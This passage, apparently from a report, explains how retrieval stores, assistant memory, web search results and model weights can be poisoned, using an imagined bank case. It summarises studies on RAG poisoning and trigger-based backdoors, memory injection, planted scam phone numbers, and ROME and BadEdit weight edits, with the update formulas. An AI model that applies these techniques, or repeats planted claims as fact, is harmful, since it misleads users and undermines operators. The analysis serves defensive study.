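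MS-MARCO, with 9,139 unpoisoned passages, is the more informative case. The retriever fetched a poisoned text for only 66% of questions under ToxicRAG, compared with 83% under CorruptRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded at least as often. Its success rate of 61% to 63% is close to the 66% retrieval rate, which suggests that the attack nearly always succeeded once the model received the narrative. A long story is apparently more convincing but harder to retrieve, since more of its words are about something else.

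Lu and colleagues did test larger HotpotQA stores, and ToxicRAG's success varied less across them than that of CorruptRAG's template. The largest store held 100,000 passages, half the number of files in the imaginary bank's store.

The table also shows that success rates carry over poorly from one experiment to another. CorruptRAG's template worked on at least 84% of questions in the paper that introduced it, but on at most 58% in Lu and colleagues' test. The two experiments used different models, retrievers, stores and scoring, so it's impossible to say which of these caused the drop.

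### How the bank's settings change the odds

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) varied the system instead of the attack. They ran 432 configurations on 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The answering models were Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b, open models newer than most of those in the earlier tests. The poisoned passage was a neutral, encyclopedia-style paragraph that repeated the question's key terms and left out the right answer.

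The choice of model affected the attack success rate most. Other things being equal, the rate was about 17 percentage points higher with gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout. Part of the reason may be that gpt-oss-120b declined to answer less often, by about 8 percentage points. Declining to answer is less helpful to users, but here it also prevented some false answers.

Keyword search was the most vulnerable retrieval method, as expected, since the poisoned passage repeats the words of the question. On average, vector search lowered the attack's success by about 7 points, and a retriever that follows links between related documents lowered it by about 14. HotpotQA remained vulnerable under every retriever.

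Pereira and colleagues also gave some systems a second copy of the store. The attack's success fell by about 4 points when the second copy was clean and rose by about 6 when it was poisoned too. Changing how the software split files into passages made little difference within the sizes they tried.

The findings on k, the number of passages retrieved, seem to conflict. Pereira and colleagues found that raising k from 2 to 5 increased the chance of a poisoned passage reaching the model by about 9 percentage points. Zou and colleagues found that raising k beyond 5 weakened their attack, although it still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions at k = 50, when poisoned texts made up about a tenth of the context. Zhang and colleagues saw little change for CorruptRAG between k = 5 and k = 30.

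The two conditions explain most of this. A larger k makes the retrieval condition easier to meet, because a poisoned text can rank lower and still be retrieved, but it makes adoption harder, because more unpoisoned passages are retrieved too. It only dilutes poisoned texts that already rank at the top, as in PoisonedRAG, but it lets in those that rank just below the cut-off. CorruptRAG's text also ranks near the top, but it claims that the other passages are all out of date, so adding more of them does little to weaken it. The bank therefore can't protect itself just by retrieving more passages.

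### What the tests leave out

All four teams chose their questions in advance and wrote poisoned texts to match. A real attacker can guess that someone at the bank will ask who runs Norvane, but he can't know the exact words. The wording makes only a small difference, though. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 87% of Natural Questions, 93% of HotpotQA and 79% of MS-MARCO. Predicting the subject is harder. A loan officer might ask whether Norvane's leadership has changed since the last credit review, or request a summary of the company's risks. The tests don't measure whether "Hale" would appear in those answers.

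The questions also have short, checkable answers, which Zou and colleagues chose because open-ended answers are difficult to score. They also tested a system that judges whether documents support or refute a claim, and the attack produced the wrong verdict for 97 of 100 claims. Even short answers are hard to score automatically. Their software counted the attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even when GPT-4 said that John Williams had composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When people checked the answers, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

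The instructions to the model favoured the attacker. Zou and colleagues told it to answer from the passages supplied and to say "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there. They didn't warn it that a passage might be false or ask it to report disagreements. An operator could easily add such a warning, though the tests don't show how much it would help.

Most of the models tested are old. Zou and colleagues presented their work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, but they tested PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which all date from 2023. The newest model Zhang and colleagues tested is GPT-4o, from 2024. None of the four teams tested a 2026 frontier model or attacked a working commercial product. Better models may more readily detect that one memo contradicts the rest of the file. But Pereira and colleagues' results are a reason not to count on this, since the attack still worked on newer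 models and its success rate differed by 17 points between two of them.

More elaborate systems reduced the damage somewhat. PoisonedRAG's success fell to between 73% and 87% when Zou and colleagues tested it on Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that assess passages before relying on them. Both designs mainly check whether a passage is relevant, and the poisoned passages are relevant. Success fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO against an agent that plans its own searches and can run several before answering. The agent writes its own search terms, which may explain part of the drop. Many current assistants work more like this agent than like the basic system, so these lower figures may describe them better.

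A company's files also differ from Wikipedia. The bank may hold only one document that says who runs Norvane, so a single poisoned memo would compete with far fewer correct passages than in the tests. But the bank's files may carry authors and dates that a well-designed system could use. Lu and colleagues left defences for later work, including filters, methods that limit the influence of any one passage, and RAGForensics, which traces a wrong answer to the text that caused it.

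### Triggers and unpredicted questions

A poisoned text can also work as a backdoor. The attacker writes it so that it ranks in the top k only for questions that contain a chosen word or topic. Xu and colleagues describe BadRAG, which uses natural subjects as triggers so that the question looks ordinary. At the bank, "Who runs Norvane?" would return Ruiz, but adding a particular project name to the question would bring up the memo about Hale.

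Other attacks alter the retriever. The attacker fine-tunes the encoder so that a trigger in the question retrieves the attacker's passage, then gets the operator to install that encoder. Replacing the encoder would remove this association, but the poisoned passage would remain in the store.

Attackers can also try to cover questions they haven't predicted. GASLITE, another attack in the survey, adjusts a text so that it ranks well for unseen questions about a chosen concept. MIRAGE has a language model play different kinds of users and writes poisoned text to suit the questions those users might ask. AGGD searches for a passage that ranks well for almost anything. But ranking well meets only the retrieval condition. When Zou and colleagues tested an earlier attack that plants strings of random characters, the retriever fetched the strings almost every time, but the model gave the attacker's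 chosen answer to at most 3% of questions.

### An assistant's memory

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, so that a user doesn't have to repeat her job or her preferences every time. The software saves notes as she works and later puts the relevant ones, or all of them, into the prompt. These notes are a corpus like the bank's document store, and the same two conditions apply. The difference is in how text gets in. If Mₜ is the memory before session t, then afterwards it is

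Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ W(sₜ)

Here sₜ is everything that passed through the session, and W is the procedure that selects what to save. The session includes the user's messages and every email, file and web page the assistant read for her. Anyone who wrote one of those texts therefore has a chance to write to her saved memory without a login or any contact with the company that runs the assistant.

Suppose the loan officer asks for a summary of a brochure that names Hale as Norvane's chief executive, and the assistant saves that in a note as a useful fact. A month later she asks for a letter to the head of Norvane. The brochure is no longer in the prompt, but the note is, so the assistant addresses the letter to Hale.

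Once the note exists, both conditions are easier to meet than in the document store. The note competes with perhaps a few dozen others instead of 200,000 files, and possibly none of them names Ruiz. The model may also have little basis for rejecting it, because it appears among things the user herself has said.

Getting W to save the claim is the harder step. A name mentioned in passing may not be worth saving, so an attacker might hide an instruction in the brochure telling the assistant to remember it. This is prompt injection, and a model that ignores commands in documents will block it. But if the instruction works even once, it leaves a plain false statement in memory, which detectors of injected commands miss.

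Xu and colleagues list three attacks of this kind on AI agents: AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA. All three plant records that affect what the agent later retrieves, plans or does. An agent misled by a false record can therefore give a wrong answer or take a wrong action, such as sending a payment request to Hale for approval.

Sellers have a motive too. A saved note that the user prefers a certain firm's products could bias every later recommendation, and to her it would look like ordinary advice. If the software stores only the note's text and date, she can't trace the preference to the page it came from. Deleting the note may not remove the claim, because the assistant may already have used the note in other sessions and saved new ones that repeat it.

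## Manipulated web pages and search results

The bank's loan officer could also put her question about Norvane to an assistant that searches the web. The attacker then needs only a page that a search engine will find and the assistant will use, rather than a login at the bank or a document that someone there will save.

### How an assistant searches

The assistant turns the user's question into one or more search queries, such as "Norvane chief executive 2026". A search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short extract called a snippet. The assistant opens a few of the pages, or relies on the snippets alone, and writes an answer from what it has read. A deep-research agent, which produces a long report, repeats these steps many times. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that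 three open-source agents retrieved an average of 6, 12.5 and 28 pages per question.

An outsider has the least influence over the queries. He can guess their subject, but he can't see them and they change from one run to the next. He has more influence over the ranking, because he can use the same optimisation tricks as marketers or post on a site that already ranks well.

An attacker's options at the reading step depend on how the assistant reads pages. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that the three agents make, so they normally see only a snippet of about 25 words. One planted sentence can make up a third of that text. A site can also detect an AI company's crawler and show it a different page from the one people see. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Great AI Manipulation* describes this trick, called cloaking. When the assistant then writes its answer, it may give a claim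 more weight because several sites repeat it.

The retrieval and adoption conditions also apply to manipulated web pages. Retrieval is usually the harder condition to meet, because the attacker's page competes with the other pages the search engine has indexed. It is easier to meet when few other pages cover the subject.

### One invented blog post

In February 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within 24 hours, Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the article as fact, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), while Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that a growing number of people have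 discovered the trick.

This demonstration covered a single topic, so it gives no success rate. The topic also suited him because his page had almost no competition, and any assistant that searched for an answer would find his. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search-trend data for the topic is a flat line. The demonstration does show that some assistants would state a claim as fact when its only source was the person it praised.

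The marketing agency Fractl tested that last step in isolation by placing an invented company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results, so the company didn't have to rank in a real search. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, was the only one that consistently called the company unverifiable and left it out. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one model in one artificial setting.

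### Questions with few good sources

Data voids, which the Pravda network exploits on political subjects, also occur in shopping. The British retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, did not keep a separate website for it. People still searched for the brand, and fraudsters put up copies of its old website. In June the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was linking to some of the copies, according to TechSpot's *PSA*. Customers who ordered received nothing and had their payment details stolen.

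Ask Silver also found a clone of the furnishings chain Dunelm, which has an official site, so a missing official site can't be the whole explanation. Ask Silver's Anna Jones suggested that someone may have poisoned the language model itself. OpenAI responded by removing the sites from its search index, which suggests that ChatGPT had found them by searching. Removing them from the index would not have been enough if the addresses had been in the model's weights.

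A question that assumes something false can also create a void. When someone asks for the French website of a brand that has no French shop, no real page exists, so the only sites that match the question well may be fakes.

### A comment on a page that agents already read

An attacker doesn't have to publish a page at all if he can add a comment to one that agents already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this with 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as cancelling a broadband contract, choosing antivirus software or finding brunch. They looked for pages that came up repeatedly within a group and defined a page's recurrence as

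recurrence of page u = (questions in the group for which the agent retrieved u) ÷ (all questions in the group)

Sites that host user-generated content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. Some pages came up repeatedly, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. An attacker who can add text to such a page doesn't need to predict how anyone will word a question.

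The researchers posted nothing online. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added about 13 words, recommending an invented product or business, to the snippet of one recurring page. If the search didn't return that page, nothing changed. The overall success rate is therefore the product of two others:

P(report names the invention) = P(page retrieved) × P(report names it, if page retrieved)

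| Agent | Page retrieved | Invention named, if retrieved | Invention named, overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The paper's abstract gives the middle range, 38% to 51%, but the last column is closer to what an attacker could expect. The comment also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of snippets. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of threads on three recurring pages, at most 4% of the retrieved text, and between 18% and 31% of all reports named the invention.

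The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. Once STORM had retrieved the comment, it always named an invented roadside-assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. Questions about weight-loss supplements were hard to attack because almost no user-written page appeared repeatedly in the search results, perhaps because health authorities' sites filled them.

A well-covered subject is still exposed if strangers can add to the pages that rank highest, which complicates the idea that thin coverage is the main weakness. People have written a great deal about cancelling broadband contracts, but so much of it is on forums that this group had more recurring user-written pages than any other. Similarly, even if there were thousands of articles about Norvane, the assistant might turn to a forum when the loan officer asks what the company is like to deal with.

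The set-up favoured the attacker in some ways. The researchers chose subjects on which forum pages were likely to appear, and picked their target pages after watching the agents' searches. A real attacker would have to guess the pages from their own searches. The software that wrote the planted text had been given 80% of the questions in each group. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the reports, and an attack counted as successful if the report contained the invented name, even with a warning. But the planted text always came last on the page, which is the worst position for an attacker.

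The team didn't attack commercial products, since that would have meant putting false text on the live web, but it did count their citations. User-written pages made up 12% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's version. Google's product looks more exposed, although citations don't show everything a system reads.

After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said that people were already trying this on them. The researchers then ran another 460 questions about supplements with little evidence behind them. An invented compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

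### Fake support numbers

Scammers have used the same weakness to get people to call them. In September 2026 the company Vigilance Security described a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, in which scammers plant false customer-service numbers for chatbots to find. The numbers appear in forum posts, reviews, PDF files and fake help pages, some of them on university and government websites. A customer who asks a chatbot how to change a flight may get the number of a call centre run by the scammers.

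The researchers phoned some of the numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the people who answered offered help with a booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that the call centres also charge far more than the official fees.

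The campaign targeted 374 brands, among them Delta, Lufthansa, Chase and Airbnb. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that this is the company's own figure and that nobody has established the campaign's full extent. The figure counts the brands that scammers impersonated, not how often a chatbot gave out a false phone number or how many people called one, and the number of victims is unknown.

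Other researchers have found similar schemes. Gizmodo reported that the security company Aurascape found scam phone numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes scammers who target people looking for a number to report a fraud, who are therefore already worried and in a hurry.

Phone numbers are especially good targets for attackers because they're short, a wrong number looks much like a right one, and the assistant can't easily check which it has. The user may also never see the page the number came from.

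### Shopping answers

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands. Each assistant answered every question three times, for a total of 6,795 answers. Podqi then checked the 4,437 sites that the assistants cited, looking at things like redirects, security certificates and whether prices made sense. Perplexity cited a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* gives the most detailed account of the study.

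Podqi flagged 718 sites as risky, of which 351 were suspected fakes or sellers of counterfeits and 367 were dead, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. A dead site can't defraud shoppers, but someone could buy its address and open a fake shop there. The percentages above combine both kinds, so they overstate how often a shopper would have encountered an active scam.

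When an answer contained a risky site, the assistants recommended it as a place to shop in 57% of cases, listed it without comment in 34% and gave a warning in 9%. ChatGPT warned in 24% of its risky answers and Perplexity in 2%. Some warnings were of little use. For example, ChatGPT cautioned that copies of Birkenstock shoes were common, then cited a dead site as a source.

Questions about a brand's regional websites produced risky sites most often, in 16% of answers. This happened even for about forty brands that had no local shop. Risky sites appeared about half as often for large brands as for small ones. We would expect both results if answers are easier to manipulate when little has been written on the question.

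Podqi wrote the questions itself and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. It also used different AI models to classify the sites in its two rounds of testing. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) notes that Podqi sells protection against such sites and that one of the brands tested, Madhappy, is a client.

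Two other tests from the same summer give an idea of how much the definition matters. In one, described by Infobae, the firm Searchable put more than 72,000 questions about British retailers to the same three assistants. In the other, described in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security company Netcraft also tested Copilot and asked about the websites of banks and large shops. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск*, gives detailed figures for Netcraft's test.

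| Test | What counted as a bad answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---:|
| Searchable | A dead link, a copy or the wrong business | About 7% of those with web addresses |
| Netcraft | A link to a malicious site | 1.7% |
| Podqi | A fake shop, a seller of counterfeits or a dead site | 9% |

Netcraft used the strictest definition and reported the lowest figure, but some of the cases it counted are alarming. For example, Copilot's first link for the bank Wells Fargo led to a fake login page. In Netcraft's earlier test, in 2025, most of the bad addresses were unclaimed ones that the models had made up, but this time the assistants recommended working sites that criminals controlled.

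### A corpus that the operator doesn't own

If the bank finds a false memo in its own store, it can delete the file, look up who uploaded it and search for others from the same person. The company that runs a web-search assistant can do none of this with a web page. It can stop its own assistant from using the page, but other assistants can still find it online. The author may be anonymous and may change the text after the assistant has read it. The company also has no trusted copy of the web to go back to.

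Responsibility is also divided among several companies. One may run the assistant, another the search engine and a third the site, while the scammers impersonate a fourth. When the Dark Sourcery researchers contacted some of the affected brands, most replied that nobody had broken into their systems, so the problem wasn't theirs. Google said that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that pays people to report security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", arguing that its model's answers vary from one query to the next. The answers do vary, but a problem that sends one in ten callers to a scammer is still worth fixing.

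### What the operator can do

Blocking a whole class of site is the simplest defence. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight platforms, including Reddit and YouTube, for one of their agents, which removed the attack they had tested. Their measurements show little harm to the agent's reports. An automated grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and citations per report fell from 14.9 to 12.9. They argue that blocking still makes reports worse and suggest, plausibly, that the grader may not notice the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking also misses any site that isn't on the list, as GDI found when its exclusion list barely changed Claude's answers.

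Filtering out individual comments would be less drastic. The team tried three statistical tests that flag improbable wording, which can catch the garbled strings some older attacks use. All three failed because the planted text read more smoothly than real forum posts, so a filter that rejected odd wording would have removed the honest comments first.

An operator could instead have a language model inspect each snippet. The researchers calculated that this would add 7% to 11% to an agent's model calls if it covered only user-written pages, and 33% to 61% if it covered everything. They didn't measure how many planted comments the check would catch, which seems more useful to know given the added calls.

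They also looked for signs of the attack in finished reports and found that a poisoned report closely resembled the clean report on the same question. But they compared this resemblance with the similarity between clean reports on different questions, which would naturally be lower. The similarity between two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. An operator would rarely have a clean version to compare against anyway.

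Lowering the rank of manipulative pages works well against familiar tricks. Antipov cites a study from Fudan University in which AI search systems screened out 99.78% of ordinary search-engine manipulation. But techniques designed for AI search doubled the chance that manipulated text would reach the answer.

The operator can also require two or more independent sources before the assistant states something as fact. This would have blocked the claim in Germain's article, since nobody else had reported on his championship. It's less effective against Dark Sourcery, whose operators plant the same phone number on several kinds of site so that the sources appear to confirm one another. The assistant would have to work out whether the pages got the number independently, which it can't do by counting them. For a phone number or a shop, it would be better to require the company's own website, if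 the assistant can identify it. Perplexity failed to do so when it presented the wrong site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy.

Warnings are the weakest measure because they leave the bad link in the answer. They also tend to be missing when people need them. When Podqi asked where to buy a brand's products, 82 answers included a risky site, and only one of those answers had a warning.

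### What search engines and site owners can do

Only the owner of a site, or the company that hosts it, can take a page down. The supplements forum changed its moderation rules after it noticed the planted comments. Reddit itself says it fights spam and coordinated campaigns, and may ask the owner of a suspicious automated account to prove a person is behind it, according to Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*. Moderators find a long advertisement easier to spot than a few words in an otherwise normal comment. If a fraudster owns the site, the brand has to go to the hosting company or the domain registrar. Next has been trying to get the Russell & Bromley copies taken down.

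A search engine can drop a page for everyone who uses its results, including other companies' assistants. In 2026 Google amended its spam policies to make explicit that they prohibit manipulating AI search answers. India TV, summarising a BBC follow-up, reports that Google calls the change a clarification of its existing position, while outside experts see it as a sign of tougher enforcement. Google therefore treats a planted page as spam to remove from its results, even though its security programme won't accept reports about such pages.

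There is little evidence that Google's policy has worked. The BBC follow-up found that chatbots sometimes add warnings or skip doubtful sites, but also that manipulators were moving to social media, influencers' posts and video. Google's Gemini had the lowest rate of risky sites in Podqi's test, but Podqi's analysts couldn't explain the difference between the assistants, and Gemini did slightly worse than ChatGPT in Searchable's test. Showing that the policy had an effect would require asking the same questions before and after the change.

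### How long a false page keeps working

Whether deleting a manipulated page keeps it from chatbots depends on which copies survive. A search engine can keep showing the old snippet until it visits the site again, and archived copies can last much longer. Dark Sourcery reports that chatbots kept drawing on copies on sites such as archive.org after the original posts were gone, while scammers added thousands of new posts a day.

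There are no good measurements of the delay. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov didn't test how long a planted comment survives moderation or how search results change over time. Germain's page is only an anecdote. The Donut reported on February 24, after the hoax had become public, that the trick still worked on Google's AI Overviews. A day later, a reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quoted a Grok answer that correctly described the article as a deliberate fake.

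Grok's answer drew on news articles, published after Germain's page, that explained the championship was invented. Most false pages never get news coverage. If the attacker's page about Hale came down tomorrow, no newspaper would report it, and an old snippet or a copy on another site might still be the best match for the loan officer's question.

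## Malicious edits to the weights

If someone had altered the model's weights, the bank's assistant might still name Hale even with web search switched off and the document store locked. The risk is greatest for organisations that download an open model and run it on their own computers, as a bank might do to keep client files private.

### Where a model looks up a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The feed-forward part contains two matrices, or grids of weights. The first turns the model's current representation of a word into a list of numbers, the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce a second list, the value, which the layer adds to the representation.

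Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of a model that matter most when it recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements. Adding random noise to the words naming the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time from a normal run. Restoring the layer 15 state at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points, and the feed-forward parts contributed far more to this recovery than attention did.

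"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that a middle layer turns the end of a name such as "Norvane" into a key, and that a weight matrix W in that layer maps the key to a value holding what the model has learned about Norvane, including that Ruiz runs it. The paper's editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes W so that the same key returns a different value.

An attacker can skip the search for the right layer. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME without tracing, using the default layer in EasyEdit, a public software library. The method is also not limited to one kind of model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) uses the same arithmetic on Mamba, which has a different internal design.

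### The update formula

Suppose that the layer already stores many pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. W is then the matrix that brings WK as close as possible to V. The attacker has one new pair: k\*, the key for Norvane, and v\*, a value that leads to "Hale". He wants a new matrix Ŵ that

minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

In other words, Norvane's key must return the new value exactly, while the stored pairs change as little as possible. The solution takes three steps:

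1. W is the best fit without the condition, so WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ.
2. With the condition, the standard method for constrained problems gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is a list of numbers still to be found. Subtracting the first equation and multiplying by C⁻¹ leaves **Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ**.
3. Requiring Ŵk\* = v\* then gives **Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)**.

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the attacker wants and the value W currently returns. The matrix added to W is "rank one", meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. C describes the directions in which the model's keys usually point, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text.

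To find k\*, the software runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averages the resulting keys. To find v\*, it adjusts a trial value until "Hale" becomes the likely continuation of "The chief executive of Norvane is". It penalizes values that change how the model continues "Norvane is a", so that the model still describes Norvane as a company. The weights stay fixed until the last step, which changes W.

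The key stands for the subject, so an edit works in only one direction. The question "Which company does Hale run?" starts from Hale's name and would need a separate edit.

### A toy edit

Take a layer whose keys and values have only two numbers each, and let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Norvane's key is (1, 0), and the attacker wants it to return (0, 1). Then

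Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

The divisor is 1. Multiplying the column Λ by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this to W gives the edited matrix, which has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Subject | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Norvane | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | An unrelated company | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | A subsidiary of Norvane | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

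The edit changes Norvane's value as the attacker intended and doesn't affect the unrelated company, but it also unintentionally changes the subsidiary's value. The subsidiary's key overlaps with Norvane's by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so the keys of unrelated subjects can overlap much less, though those of related subjects are more likely to overlap.

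C reduces the leak along directions that are common in the Wikipedia sample and increases it along rare ones. If Norvane's key were (0.6, 0.8) instead, and C were the identity, the key (0, 1) would receive 80% of the change meant for Norvane. If many stored keys pointed along (0, 1), so that C's second diagonal entry were 4 instead of 1, that share would fall to 38%, but the share reaching the key (1, 0) would rise from 60% to 115%.

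Replacing the key's value can also alter other facts about Norvane, such as the company's headquarters and founding date, because they may depend on the same key. The penalty on "Norvane is a" limits this damage but doesn't measure changes to each fact.

### Planting misinformation and bias

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to plant 100 false common-sense claims (for example, that vaccines contain microchips) and 100 false claims full of technical terms. They tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3, two versions of Mistral, Alpaca and Vicuna.

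When asked directly, the edited models gave the false answer for 45% to 90% of the common-sense claims and 52% to 83% of the technical ones. Llama 3 had the highest rate for common-sense claims (90%) and the lowest for technical ones (52%). Chen and colleagues conclude that common-sense falsehoods are easier to plant, but when ROME was used and the questions were direct, this held for only three of the five models.

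The difference is much clearer when a question uses another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" instead of "vaccines". The false answer then appeared for 23% to 72% of the common-sense claims but only 6% to 29% of the technical ones. An edit changes the value for one key, and another name for the same thing may produce a rather different key. An edit to "Norvane" might therefore fail when the loan officer types the company's ticker symbol.

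Chen and colleagues also planted stereotypes. After the edits, Llama 3 gave the biased answer to 92% of the test questions about gender, up from 44%, and to all of those about race, up from 15%. Each set had fewer than 30 questions. Planting a single biased sentence about gender also made the model's answers about race, religion and sexual orientation more biased. These results are averages over five sentences that differed widely in their effects, so the size of the spillover is uncertain.

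Youssef and colleagues describe a similar spillover in work on safety training. When researchers used ROME to plant one unethical response, the model gave more unethical responses on other topics.

### A backdoor from 15 examples

A backdoor is harder to write into the weights than a false fact, because the trigger has to work in any sentence but its key varies with the words around it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore used several key-value pairs in *BadEdit*, where ROME uses one. They took 15 example inputs and inserted a rare, meaningless word into a copy of each as the trigger. The copies supplied keys at the trigger's position and values that led to the attacker's output, and the originals supplied pairs that preserved the normal answer.

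The change to each layer is the sum of two parts:

Δ = R₁K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹ + R₂K₂ᵀ(C + K₂K₂ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the trigger keys and K₂ holds the ordinary keys. R₁ and R₂ measure how far the layer's current values are from the values the attacker wants. Li and colleagues spread the change over three neighbouring layers and wrote the key-value pairs in small batches, because the pairs interfered when written all at once.

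They tested the method on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The table gives the backdoored model's attack success rate when the trigger was present, before and after further training on clean data.

| Attacker's output | GPT-2 XL, before | GPT-2 XL, after | GPT-J, before | GPT-J, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls any film review negative | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
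| Files any news story under sport | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Gives anyone's mother tongue as Hungarian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Responds negatively on any topic | 96% | 83% | 97% | 84% |

The edit took two minutes on GPT-2 XL and just over six on GPT-J. Without the trigger, accuracy on the first three tasks changed by at most about one percentage point. If the bank downloaded such a model and trained it on its own clean documents, the backdoor would probably survive.

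Li and colleagues also found that the attack on GPT-2 XL worked nearly every time, whichever layers between 15 and 35 they edited. But both models are old and weak. Without examples in the prompt, the unedited GPT-2 XL judged only 58% of film reviews correctly, when guessing would get about half right.

### How well an edit stays hidden

In the most recent study, *EditRisk-Bench* (May 2026), Mao, Lin and colleagues took false facts, biased statements and unsafe answers from existing datasets, planted them in several models and measured the side effects. The table shows how Llama 3 8B changed when they used ROME to plant false facts.

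| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gives the planted answer when asked directly or in other words | 22% | 99% |
| Gives it when asked a related question | 22% | 58% |
| Keeps its answers to questions the edit shouldn't affect (locality) | – | 42% |
| Reaches the conclusion that follows from the planted fact (multi-hop) | 16% | 21% |
| General knowledge: BoolQ | 62.2% | 61.1% |
| General knowledge: Natural Questions | 33.0% | 31.9% |
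| Arithmetic problems: GSM8K | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Drawing inferences from text: NLI | 85.2% | 83.9% |

The 3% that Liu and colleagues got from ROME came from a long stream of edits, so the two figures aren't comparable.

Mao and colleagues conclude from the last four rows that malicious edits are highly stealthy. Those scores show that the edits didn't break the model, and a repository that screened uploads with these benchmarks would accept it. But a general benchmark covers a wide range of subjects, and if no question mentions Norvane, a model can get everything about Norvane wrong without losing a point.

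The locality figure is a better guide to what a more curious user would notice. Of the answers that should have stayed the same, 58% changed. Many of the questions probably concern subjects close to the edited one, since they come from a dataset built to study how edits spread. This fits the toy example, in which the damage affected the subsidiary but not the unrelated company. Someone who knows Norvane well and asks a dozen questions about it might therefore find several mistakes.

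The results on multi-hop questions support the same conclusion. These questions use the planted fact as one step, such as asking where the head of Norvane went to university. The edit raised the share of answers consistent with the planted fact by only five percentage points. An edited model might therefore name Hale as the head of Norvane but give Ruiz's university, a contradiction that would make the deception less convincing and could expose it.

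Multi-hop accuracy was higher (46%) when the planted facts were real changes over time, which are closer to a change of chief executive. Mao and colleagues think plausible updates are easier for a model to use in its reasoning. But the questions in that set also needed fewer steps, so plausibility may not fully explain the difference.

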